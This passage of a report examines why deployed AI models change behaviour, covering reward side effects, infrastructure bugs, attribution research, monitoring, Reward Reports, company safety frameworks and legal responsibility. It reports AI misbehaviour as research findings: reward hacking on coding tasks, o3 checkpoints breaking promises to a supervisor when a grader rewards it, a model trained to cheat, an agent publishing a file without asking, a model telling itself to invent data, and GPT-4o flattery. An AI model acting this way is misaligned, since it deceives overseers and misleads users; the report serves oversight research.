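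The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but a third of the mentions came from responses without it. OpenAI therefore measured the rate of mentions during training with and without the prompt, and found that both rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions with the prompt tripled from 2% to 6%, mentions without it might have tripled from 0.03% to 0.09%. This is good evidence that the habit spread to responses without the prompt, because the comparison did not involve ChatGPT's users. However, another reward or dataset could have raised both rates.

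OpenAI thinks reused training data then amplified the habit:

1. The reward favoured playful replies, some of which mentioned creatures.
2. The model began to mention creatures more often.
3. Some of the model's replies became examples for supervised training.
4. Training on those examples made the habit stronger.

GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI had found the cause. Its supervised data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The data also mentioned frogs, but most of those uses were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. The presence of these words in the data makes the loop plausible but doesn't show how much it contributed to the increase.

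OpenAI has since removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of the training data. Because it did both, a later model without goblins wouldn't show which step mattered more. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, it could only add an instruction to the prompt. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that the instruction appeared twice and banned the creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction, so anyone can compare how the same weights behave with and without the ban.

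### How a habit spreads beyond its prompt

Controlled experiments support the idea that a habit a model learns under one prompt can appear under others. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models on replies containing the word "Goblin", always under one system prompt, and then tested them under others. They did this for 15 prompts and four behaviours in total, which produced 120 trained models.

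How far a learned habit spread to other prompts depended heavily on the prompt used in training. After one model was trained under "You are a helpful assistant", goblins appeared in 56.0% of its replies under that prompt and 39.4% under other prompts. Habits learned under more unusual prompts tended to spread less. The researchers measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its state without a system prompt. Habits spread less when this distance was larger, with average correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 in the two models.

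The order of training also affected how far the habit spread. In one test, a model that learned the goblin habit under a special prompt showed it 63.5 percentage points more often under that prompt than elsewhere. If the model had first learned the habit without a system prompt, the difference shrank to 4.8 points. This fits OpenAI's loop, in which reused examples could have made the habit spread more easily from later Nerdy training. However, Zhao and colleagues taught the habit through examples rather than a reward, so their result shows that such a spread is possible but doesn't confirm that it happened in ChatGPT.

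A penalty for changing the model's replies when there was no system prompt cut the rate of goblins under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly to 61.0%. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, a similar penalty reduced reward hacking on coding problems from 42–55% to at most 0.2%, with little loss of accuracy.

Rewarding a style can also break something that used to work. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that wrote its own software tools. Tools with several helper functions earned high rewards early in training, so the agent wrote more such tools, until the name it declared for a tool no longer matched any function in the code. The problem was visible in a separate count of mismatched names but barely visible in the total reward.

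### When the weights are not to blame

Users often suspect a new or secretly weakened model when answers get worse. In August 2025 they began to complain about Anthropic's Claude, and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* put the decline down to three infrastructure bugs:

- From 5 August, some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change in how Anthropic spread the load then pushed the share up to 16% in the worst hour.
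- From 25 August, a wrong setting occasionally made very unsuitable words probable, so an English answer might contain Thai.
- In late August, new code for choosing words exposed a fault in a compiler (software that translates code for a chip), and the most probable word sometimes disappeared from consideration. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the fault. Engineers removed it because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

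About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Even a low error rate can affect this many people. If each message has an independent 1% chance of being misrouted, someone who sends 36 messages has a 30% chance of at least one error (1 − 0.99³⁶). The actual errors were clustered, because follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first. Some users therefore had repeated problems while others noticed nothing, and their reports conflicted.

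Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The company's privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most conversations that users hadn't reported. Each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports didn't point to a single cause. For the compiler fault, engineers reproduced the error on one kind of chip and got correct results on ordinary processors. They never reproduced it on Sonnet 4, so its effect there is unconfirmed. They reversed the change on that model as a precaution.

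Claude Code had a similar episode in spring 2026, which Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces to three changes in the product around the models:

| Change | Dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March – 7 April | Faster but less capable answers |
| Bug in a cost-saving feature | 26 March – 10 April | After an hour's break, the agent lost its earlier reasoning at every turn |
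| Prompt line limiting the length of replies | 16 – 20 April | Worse code |

Together the problems looked like one broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic could quickly rule out the models because customers who used them directly, without Claude Code, saw no decline. The bug took longer to find because two unrelated experiments kept staff from seeing it. The prompt line had passed several weeks of testing. Engineers caught it only when they removed lines one at a time and used a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. A drop that small is easy to mistake for noise unless engineers compare the two versions question by question.

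OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex in October 2025 and found no single large cause. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the company moved all its employees to the version that customers used, removed over 60 optional settings and linked each user report to the exact hardware involved. A dedicated team then tested one hypothesis after another. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence affected under 0.25% of sessions. Recent changes to the system prompt had done no harm.

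Changes in how people used Codex explained part of the change in behaviour. More sessions had become so long that the model had to summarise the conversation and continue from the summary, and tests confirmed that each summary hurt performance. Users had also connected more outside tools. Both changes would lower average quality even if the weights and the serving software stayed the same.

### Retraining without the suspected cause

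The most direct way to test whether a reward or dataset caused a behaviour is to retrain the model without it. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) applied this test to a small model with a planted habit of answering the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". A few examples introduced the habit, and a bonus reward then reinforced it. Removing the replies that had earned the bonus reduced the habit by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other replies at random changed nothing, which is strong evidence that the rewarded replies had strengthened the habit.

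One retraining run isn't enough to identify the cause. In the main experiment, three runs with identical settings but different random seeds produced the habit in 100%, 40% and 70% of test replies. If a company retrained once without a suspect reward and the habit fell from 100% to 40%, the drop might be due only to chance. If a run costs $1 million, five runs with the reward and five without it cost $10 million. Repeating only the last stage of training or using a smaller model is cheaper, but a smaller model may never develop the habit.

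The cause can also be a very small part of the reward. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model's preference for one animal over another passed to a second model through the judge's scores. The part of the reward that differed between judges made up only a few per cent of the reward's variance. When the researchers removed that part, the second model no longer picked up the preference, although it changed just as much in other ways. A team that looks only at the reward with the largest weight could therefore miss the cause.

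Removing one change at a time can mislead when causes interact. If either of two rewards is enough to produce a behaviour, removing just one has no effect, so neither appears to be a cause. If the behaviour needs both, as may have happened with the flattery in the GPT-4o update, removing either one stops it, so each appears to be the sole cause. Testing every combination would reveal these interactions, but four changes require 2⁴ = 16 versions.

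Testing each change separately is practical for prompts and settings. For example, a company can randomly and independently include or omit each of four prompt lines for every user, so that everyone's data help to test all four. Rewards are much harder to test this way because each combination needs its own trained model. Keeping a random group of users on the old version, as described earlier, is easier, but it can't show which part of an update was responsible.

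### Estimating the influence of training examples

Researchers have tried to avoid retraining by estimating each example's influence from its gradient, which gives the adjustment that training on the example would make to the weights. An example gets a high score if this adjustment points in the same direction as one that would strengthen the habit. Nautiyal tested several versions of this method on the planted habit, whose cause was already known.

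The methods identified the training steps responsible for the habit more than four times as well as chance. But ranking the steps by gradient size, without any reference to the habit, did about as well and beat or matched the best method in two of three runs. This happened because the training algorithm compares several replies to one prompt and learns nothing when they all earn the same reward. The planted bonus made the replies' rewards differ, so the steps that contained it had large gradients whichever habit it rewarded.

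Finding the individual replies was harder still. One method scored 0.624 in one test, where 0.5 is guessing, and 0.526 when Nautiyal generated new replies from the same checkpoint. More promisingly, the gradient of the word "QZXBT" pointed towards the habit in all three runs. This is one researcher's work on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and real habits are probably harder to trace because their causes are less concentrated. OpenAI could look for goblins with a simple text search, but that wouldn't work for flattery because it has no such keyword.

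### Comparing checkpoints during training

Saved checkpoints can show when a behaviour appeared, which narrows down its possible causes. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, used four checkpoints to study how reinforcement learning had changed OpenAI's o3 model. The checkpoints came from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. The researchers were looking for reward-seeking, in which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader, the automated process that scores its work, will reward.

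A model that wants to please the grader and one that wants to help the user look the same whenever the grader rewards helpful work. The researchers separated them in three steps:

1. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards one thing and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of a checkpoint on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
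3. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured the difference in behaviour.

Putting the same claims in a prompt would have been simpler, but the model might have disbelieved them or suspected a test. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and breaking it to finish the job.

| Promises broken | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty | Gap |
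|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The team also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. With three choices, six pairs of authorities (such as grader against users) and two directions, this took 36 trained copies of each checkpoint. They measured the gap in log-odds, which allows fair comparisons when rates are close to 0% or 100%:

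Δ = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q))

Here p and q are the rates in the two copies. For the broken promises, Δ is about 0.7 at the early checkpoint and 4.2 at the late one. In the coding tests, the average gap grew during training for every pair that included the grader and changed little for pairs such as users against leadership. If the only cause were that later checkpoints absorb documents better, all the gaps should have grown. The growth was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two.

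These results come from a single training run, and they link reward-seeking to that run but not to any particular reward within it. Højmark and colleagues came closer to a causal test by comparing an open model, gpt-oss-120b, with a copy that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained in a way that taught it to cheat on coding tasks. The average gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the copy. With a second model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

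Most investigations leave out one possible cause, reward-seeking. A model may behave well in tests because it expects a grader to reward good behaviour, and differently with users because it expects no such reward. Its behaviour would then seem to change at release even though the weights, prompt and servers stayed the same.

### What outsiders can find out

People outside the company usually see only the model's replies, which can easily mislead them about what has changed. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. But every number in their first test was prime. When Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested numbers that weren't, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". GPT-4's behaviour had changed a great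 deal, but it had been poor at recognising primes all along. Chen, Zaharia and Zou also counted code as broken if it was wrapped in formatting marks, even when the code itself was fine.

Later methods are better at detecting that something has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 endpoints, the addresses at which companies offer models to other software. Each check requested a single token and its probability. Over more than four months, the researchers found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. When they asked for explanations, the providers Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details.

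Some endpoints don't reveal probabilities. For these, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) proposes prompts on which two possible next tokens are almost tied. The chance that the model picks the first is

1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

where g is the difference between the two tokens' scores and T is the temperature, a setting for randomness. With a tie, the chance is 50%. If an update shifts g to just 0.02 and T is 0.01, it jumps to 88%, which a few dozen cheap requests would reveal. The researchers tried the method on 131 endpoints. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead uses one fixed set of ordinary prompts, which doesn't need replacing after each change.

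These methods matter because last month's safety test may have covered a different configuration from the one now running under the same model name, as *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out. But the methods can't identify what caused a change or show whether users would care about it. For example, new hardware could shift the probabilities slightly without making any answer worse.

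Users of coding agents can learn more, because much of the agent runs on their own machines and leaves detailed logs. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had begun to edit files after less research and that its reasoning had become shallower. InfoQ (2026) notes that these symptoms closely match Anthropic's explanation of April 2026, although it doesn't confirm all her claims. She couldn't have determined from the logs alone which of the three changes was responsible.

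An outside developer found a cause that OpenAI had missed. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch traced one Codex fault to a security change released on 1 October 2025. The change made Codex run commands with different settings from the user's own, and some commands fell back to other behaviour without a clear error message. OpenAI's investigation that month had compared versions from before and after the change and found no loss of quality. The fault appeared only on computers with certain settings, which OpenAI's test machines may not have had. Fitch reported it in January 2026, with steps to reproduce it, and a fix followed the next day.

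Chatbot users rarely have that kind of access. In August 2026, many noticed that ChatGPT had started to swear. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* suggests that the chatbot was matching the tone of informal conversations, and points to a new edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, which discourages swearing but lets context override this rule. The journalist says he doesn't know whether the change was deliberate. Publishing a new Model Spec can't change a model by itself, so it could explain the swearing only if the training or system prompt had also changed.

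A new model is a more likely cause. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced on 6 August that free users would get GPT-5.6 Luna by default. Jordan News' *ChatGPT uses profanity more frequently as users notice sudden shift*, relaying a Business Insider report, dates the swearing to about the same time. The same announcement gave paying users an updated model, so the date alone can't distinguish between the two model changes. A serving fault is less likely. IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026) records one on 14 August, but it affected a different model and lasted about ten hours, while users had been posting examples of the swearing for two weeks.

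Greater attention could explain part of the surge. If people have a billion conversations with ChatGPT in a week and it swears unprompted in one in a million, there are 1,000 examples to share. One popular post can then prompt hundreds of people to share theirs. Some users also thought ChatGPT was copying their language.

An outsider could test some of this by sending 1,000 polite prompts to Luna and to its predecessor, GPT-5.5, with no memory and no system prompt. If only Luna's replies contained swearing, the new weights would be the likely cause. If neither model's did, the cause might be ChatGPT's system prompt, its memory or the users' own tone. Only OpenAI could then check which reward or training data caused the swearing, and it declined to comment.

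## Who does the monitoring inside organisations

Monitoring helps users only if someone has the job of looking for faults and the authority to act on them. Some testers had doubts about OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update before its release, but they couldn't stop the launch. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) shows that many organisations haven't settled who should do this work. The report, also known as NIST AI 800-4, collects practitioners' views for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that writes technical standards and guidance.

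### Three workshops and 87 papers

NIST held three online workshops in April and May 2025. Two were small and invitation-only, one with 33 people from federal agencies and the other with 26 from universities, civil society and industry. The hosts asked them six open questions, including what they monitored and what prevented them from monitoring more. The third workshop had 157 participants, who proposed their own categories of monitoring before they saw and criticised NIST's draft. Rao and colleagues give the total as over 250, but these headcounts add up to 216.

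The team also reviewed published papers, starting with 23 and following citations and suggestions until it had 87. Each paper had to describe real monitoring or improve ways of measuring deployed systems. Reviewers then sorted participants' remarks and passages from the papers by type of monitoring and type of difficulty.

This method can reveal which problems people encounter but not how common they are, because the participants weren't a random sample. In the largest workshop, about 84 people described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distributors of AI systems (they could choose more than one role). The quotations are anonymous and come from notes, not recordings, so a reader can't tell whether a complaint came from a large bank or a small start-up, or whether anyone else in the room agreed. Participants may also have been reluctant to describe their own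 failures to a government agency. They spoke in spring 2025, so some of their problems may have been solved since.

### Six kinds of monitoring

Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories. The examples here are invented and concern a bank's chatbot.

| Category | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of questions about fees that it answers correctly |
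| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Waiting times and failed requests |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Whether customers understand its advice and rely on it too much |
| Security | Is it safe from attacks and misuse? | Attempts to obtain another customer's data |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and other rules? | Whether it gives the required warnings about loans |
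| Large-scale impacts | Does it help people to flourish? | Whether customers end up deeper in debt |

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, and security made up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors. This is plausible, but a workshop attended mainly by security engineers would have produced different proportions.

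When an agent is trained by reward, the categories can also hide how one result is connected to another. If the bank rewards its chatbot for satisfying customers, the chatbot may learn to leave out unwelcome warnings about loans. The team that monitors satisfaction would see an improvement, but only the compliance team would see the missing warnings that caused it, so somebody has to look at both teams' charts together.

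### What gets in the way

A coding agent's work may pass through an editor, a server that chooses the model, the model, a search tool and the user's own computer. If each keeps a separate log, an engineer who wants to know why the agent deleted a file has to combine evidence from several logs. Rao and colleagues identify this fragmentation as a barrier to operational monitoring. When several agents are working, communication delays also make it impossible to record what all of them are doing at the same instant. Giving every request one identifier, which each component copies into its log, would solve much of the problem. There would still be a legal barrier, since logs may contain personal data that a company can't share without consent.

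**Missing ground truth.** Ground truth is the correct answer that a team can check the agent's answer against. For live conversations, it is often late, expensive or nonexistent. For example, nobody may know whether a chatbot's tax advice was right until the tax office replies a year later. Without ground truth, teams tend to measure whatever is easy to collect, which participants called the streetlight effect. They also mentioned Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it to control something. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are vulnerable to both problems because they are among the easiest data to collect and companies train on them.

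**Feedback between people and AI.** Participants thought that practitioners paid too little attention to how people and AI systems change each other. One asked how to document "interpretive drift", the changes in users' behaviour that come from using the system. Another asked how a tighter loop between monitoring and intervention would affect the monitoring of drift. This question is especially important for real-time RL, because if an agent retrains on complaints every few hours, complaints may fall because it has improved or because it has learned to hide its mistakes. Rao and colleagues record the question but don't answer it.

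Organisations have weak incentives to monitor because monitoring costs money and often brings bad news. Participants said that companies had little reason to report incidents, and that customers had no incentive to pay for monitoring unless they already saw its value. One complained that getting approval for a study of users could take months, even if the study was exempt from the usual rules on research with people. These procedures exist partly to protect people, but they can delay research that would reveal harm to them.

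### Between developer and deployer

Participants repeatedly asked who should monitor the systems, who was responsible for fixing incidents, and who could act on the findings. Rao and colleagues list these as open questions. A developer doesn't know how customers use its model unless those customers monitor their use and report it. Deployers struggled to check new features as fast as vendors released them. Some didn't know which AI systems their staff used, because staff used personal accounts.

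This division can hide a fault that would be obvious if the two sides shared their data. Suppose an update makes a model overconfident about loan terms, and complaints at one bank rise from 40 to 55 a month. The bank could reasonably dismiss this as chance, since monthly counts fairly often differ by about 1.5 standard errors. But if 200 banks use the model and each has the same increase, total complaints rise from 8,000 to 11,000, or about 22 standard errors. The developer could discover the problem within a month, but only if the banks sent it their counts.

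A contract could require deployers to send monthly counts of complaints by type, without customers' names. In return, the developer could announce each change and keep the old version available for a few weeks. Neither promise would be practical with a new checkpoint every five hours, so a bank should be able to stay on a fixed version.

### What a Reward Report contains

Reward Reports, which Gilbert and colleagues proposed in 2022 and revised in 2023, would put many of these responsibilities in writing. Developers already publish model cards, which describe a model at one point in time. Gilbert and colleagues argue that even a series of model cards isn't enough, because it doesn't record why designers chose particular learning algorithms, what they expected the algorithms to do, or what evidence would cast doubt on those expectations.

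The template has 26 headings in six parts:

1. **System details:** who runs the system, when the reward is in force and whom to contact.
2. **Optimisation intent:** the goal, the performance and oversight metrics, and known cases of reward hacking.
3. **Institutional interface:** the organisations and people affected, and how they can contest what the system does.
4. **Implementation:** how the designers calculate the reward, where the data come from and how often they retrain.
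5. **Evaluation:** the tests, and how well they predict behaviour in live use.
6. **System maintenance:** the schedule for reviews, the update triggers and the changelog.

Designers have to explain why they monitor each oversight metric and why they have kept it out of the reward. When a metric moves in the wrong direction, the obvious fix is to add it to the reward, as Cursor did with Composer's edit rate. Teams often overlook that this removes an independent check. They are more likely to notice the loss, and the need for a new check, if they have to move the metric from the list of oversight metrics to the list of reward components.

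MovieLens, a film recommendation site that researchers at the University of Minnesota have run since 1997, is a simple example. Its ranking score is

0.9 × rank by predicted rating + 0.1 × rank by recent popularity

Both ranks run from 0 to 1. Before version 4.0, the score used only the predicted rating, so anyone who notices that popular films have moved up the list can look up when and why that happened. The team also counts logins and active users, but doesn't try to increase them through the ranking. A commercial video site might well put similar measures in its reward.

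Update triggers are events that require revisiting the report before its next scheduled review. For example, a metric might cross a safety threshold, or a group with the right to demand an audit might do so.

Gilbert and colleagues consider the changelog the main difference between their documentation and other kinds. Designers record each change, its date, the reason for it and the effect they expect. At the next update they compare the result with their prediction. Recording the prediction helps because people easily persuade themselves afterwards that they intended whatever happened. If a team predicts that a new reward will leave the number of edits unchanged and the number then falls by a fifth, the team can't easily call the fall a success.

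### Who could switch off BlenderBot 3?

In August 2022, Meta released BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot meant to improve through users' feedback. Gilbert and colleagues wrote a Reward Report for it from public documents, with help from Meta's team. They wanted to know which outputs would make the designers take the chatbot offline, and who could veto its public operation.

The completed report doesn't settle either question. It suggests that Meta might retrain the chatbot after a major scandal like the one over Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users got to produce offensive messages. But by January 2023, Meta's team hadn't specified any such condition or said publicly how often it would retrain the model. Users who objected to a message could vote it down and give a reason, or write to the project's public code page, where response times varied widely.

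Before a chatbot causes problems, the company running it should name someone with the authority to switch it off.

The BlenderBot report also does not clearly separate the two kinds of metric. It lists the share of messages on unsafe topics as an oversight metric, but elsewhere describes a reward based on reducing safety risk. If the same classifier supplied both the metric and the reward, the share could fall simply because the model had learned to avoid whatever the classifier recognised. Outside readers can spot this conflict only because both entries appear in the same document.

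### A log that nobody acted on

Gilbert and colleagues also wrote a changelog for an imaginary traffic system at a motorway exit near Oakland, California. The system advises self-driving cars on speed and lanes to prevent traffic jams. The state transport department runs it and meets officials from two cities about every six weeks.

| Date in 2021 | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1 January | The system goes live |
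| 14 February | It performs worse than in simulation, so engineers lengthen the simulated road from 500 to 800 metres and retrain it |
| 1 April | It is holding back diesel vehicles; officials add diesel traffic to the oversight metrics but change nothing else |
| 15 May | Diesel traffic at the exit has fallen significantly; no other substantial changes |
| 12 June | Residents complain about diesel vehicles on their streets, and officials call an emergency meeting |

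At the June meeting, officials read the earlier log entries and quickly worked out why the vehicles had moved. The log had contained a warning for ten weeks, but nobody had acted on it. Officials had chosen the right metric in April without deciding how large a fall would be too large or who would have to respond. This fictional example shows why each metric needs a threshold and an owner from the start.

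### Cost, secrecy and speed

The BlenderBot 3 example involved a company, but the researchers wrote the report themselves. This shows that a company can cooperate with the format, but not that its engineers would keep a report up to date for years. They might not, for three reasons.

The first is the staff time required. A company that releases a checkpoint every five hours releases about 1,750 a year. At half an hour per entry, writing the changelog would take about 875 hours, roughly half of one person's working year. A large company has the staff for that, but few people would read 1,750 nearly identical entries, and whoever wrote them would soon stop thinking about what they wrote.

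It would be better to divide the work between software and people. Software can record each checkpoint's name, training data, reward weights and test scores. People need to write an entry only when they change the reward, a data source or a metric, or when a result crosses a threshold. Gilbert and colleagues expected real-time retraining to become more common and to increase the need for these reports. They were right about the need, but when retraining is that frequent, a report is practical only if software writes most of it.

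Secrecy is harder to deal with. Reward weights are commercially valuable, and Rao and colleagues cite trade secrets and legal exposure as reasons why companies disclose so little. A company can protect its trade secrets by publishing a short report and keeping the full one internal, so that its engineers can still look up what changed when something goes wrong. But even an internal report might become evidence in court, so managers may prefer vague entries to one showing that a team knew about a harm in April and did nothing until June. A confidential review by an outside auditor would help, provided the auditor could also question the engineers.

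A Reward Report doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. For OpenAI's April 2025 launch, a report would have shown a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and no oversight metric for sycophancy. Together, those two entries would have given a reader good reason to delay the launch, although the report wouldn't have supplied the missing sycophancy test.

### A sample entry

This entry is for an imaginary coding assistant with a new checkpoint every five hours.

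**Date:** 14 October 2026

**Change:** The reward weight for edits that users keep rises from 0.4 to 0.5.

**Reason:** In September, users rewrote more of the assistant's edits than usual.

**Prediction:** The share of edits kept will rise by one or two percentage points. The assistant will attempt as many edits as before.

**Fallback:** The last checkpoint from 13 October.

| Oversight metric | Threshold | Owner | Action |
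|---|---|---|---|
| Edits attempted on 500 fixed requests that need one (now 92%) | Below 88% | Training engineer on duty | Block the checkpoint and keep users on the last one that passed |
| Serious bugs that reviewers find in 200 accepted edits each week (now 8) | 15 or more | Head of code quality | Stop updates and return users to the fallback within a day |
| Confirmed cases of the assistant deleting a user's work without permission | One | Safety engineer on duty | Stop updates within an hour, tell the user and search for similar cases |

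The first threshold is just over three standard errors below the usual rate, so it should cause about one false alarm a year. The second is less sensitive. If the number of serious bugs doubled, reviewers would have about a 65% chance of reaching the threshold in any one week, and nearly 90% over two weeks. Checking more edits would reveal the increase sooner but take more of the reviewers' time. The third threshold is one confirmed case, which is serious enough to investigate without a statistical test.

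Because the team uses the first metric to decide which checkpoints to release, it should replace the 500 requests from time to time. It should keep the bug count out of both the reward and the routine choice of checkpoints, so that at least one measure of quality remains independent.

Each owner needs a deputy and permission to act without asking anyone. No owner's bonus should depend on how many people use the assistant.

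### What companies publish about responsibility

The best-known company frameworks mostly deal with disasters. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. But the framework covers only "severe harm", which means death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. Flattery was not among the tracked risks when OpenAI updated the framework on 15 April 2025, nine days before the flattering version of GPT-4o began to reach users.

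OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, sets a lower threshold, which includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. It covers cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model. For manipulation, OpenAI considers monitoring after release more useful than testing beforehand. Its examples are election interference and other organised campaigns, and don't include a chatbot flattering a lonely user.

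OpenAI's section on responsibility assigns duties to companies rather than individuals. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for compliance in the EU, where its board also oversees the risks. The section identifies which company a regulator should contact, but not who can order a rollback outside working hours. OpenAI says "response teams" investigate and contain incidents under a separate plan that covers a wider range of safety incidents. Reports can come from automatic monitoring, employees, users or the press.

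OpenAI's framework resembles a Reward Report in some ways. OpenAI considers updating its risk report on its most capable models every six months, and sooner if further training materially changes what a model can do or a serious incident occurs. It also promises to publish important changes to the framework in a changelog within 30 days. But the changelog doesn't cover changes to the models, and the framework doesn't include reward weights or thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

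OpenAI (2025) said in a February update on its voluntary commitments that its platform safety teams monitored usage and model behaviour in live products, took action against users when necessary, and passed what they learned to the teams that make models safer. The platform safety teams were therefore already responsible for monitoring live behaviour when the GPT-4o update came out two months later.

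OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026, describes how the company will track, investigate and disclose unexpected or concerning conduct by its models. It came with six reports from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company also introduced a process for staff to report safety issues internally.

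Behaviour can qualify for reporting under OpenAI's framework without harming thousands of people. In one reported example, an agent that had computed an answer with code uploaded a file to the public internet, without asking the user, so that it would have an online source to cite. In another, a model in training generated an instruction to itself to invent missing data. Either behaviour could harm an ordinary customer. But OpenAI found all six reported cases during training or evaluation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026), so they don't show how well the company finds such behaviour in live use. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, called the framework a step in the right direction but noted that the process "remains internal and voluntary".

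Anthropic's main framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), covers only catastrophic risks, such as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. It leaves other concerns to the company's usage policy and its research on social effects. Versions of the policy before 2026 committed the company to appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. One of those versions made keeping that post part of carrying out the policy across the company. Putting one identifiable person in charge is sensible, and companies could do the same for agents' everyday behaviour.

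Anthropic plans to gather the logs of all its critical AI development work in one place and have AI search them for problems, including training data or processes that conflict with its published principles for Claude. The search might also catch everyday faults, such as a reward for talking about goblins, before they affect a released model. The plan does not cover what happens to customers after release.

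| Document | Main scope | Covers everyday behaviour towards users? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | Severe risks, such as over 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident | Mostly no; the separate incident plan is broader |
| OpenAI's misalignment framework | Unexpected or concerning conduct by models | Partly; the first six cases came from training and evaluation |
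| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Catastrophic risks | No; other policies and research cover it |
| A Reward Report | Whatever the system's reward encourages | Yes, if the team chooses suitable metrics |

A high threshold makes sense for deciding when to halt the development of a model, but it can miss harm that is spread thinly. If bad advice from a chatbot costs 100 million people $20 each, the total is $2 billion, yet no single incident costs more than $20. Incident reports can miss such harm too. Rao and colleagues note that harm spread across thousands of people may be invisible in any individual case. To find it, an organisation needs someone whose job is to add up the small losses.

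## Who is answerable in law

A company can decide for itself whether to give anyone that job, but the law can require the company to look for harm, report it, or pay the people it injures. Before most of the current rules existed, a philosopher doubted that anyone could fairly be held responsible for what a machine does if it keeps learning.

### The responsibility gap

When a machine does harm, the manufacturer is normally responsible if the operator followed the instructions, and the operator is responsible if not. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that this division depends on control, since it is fair to blame people only for what they could have foreseen and prevented. A machine that learns after release changes its own rules as it works, so its maker can no longer predict what it will do. He concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought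 unrealistic, or accept that some harm will be nobody's fault.

The main reply is that people still make the important choices, including whether to release the system, what to reward, how often to retrain it, who watches it and when to switch it off. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground is to blame if it bites a child, even if they couldn't predict which child. In the same way, OpenAI couldn't have predicted every flattering reply from GPT-4o, but it had chosen to reward the model for users' approval.

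This reply works particularly well for real-time RL. Matthias's argument fits a robot that learns alone in someone's home better than it fits a chatbot on its developer's servers, where the company can inspect every version and withdraw it within a day.

Blame is harder to assign when a careful company causes a kind of harm that nobody had seen before. It may also be hard to assign when a hundred employees each made a small and reasonable decision, which can happen even with machines that don't learn. But the law can make a company compensate people even if no employee did anything wrong.

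### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

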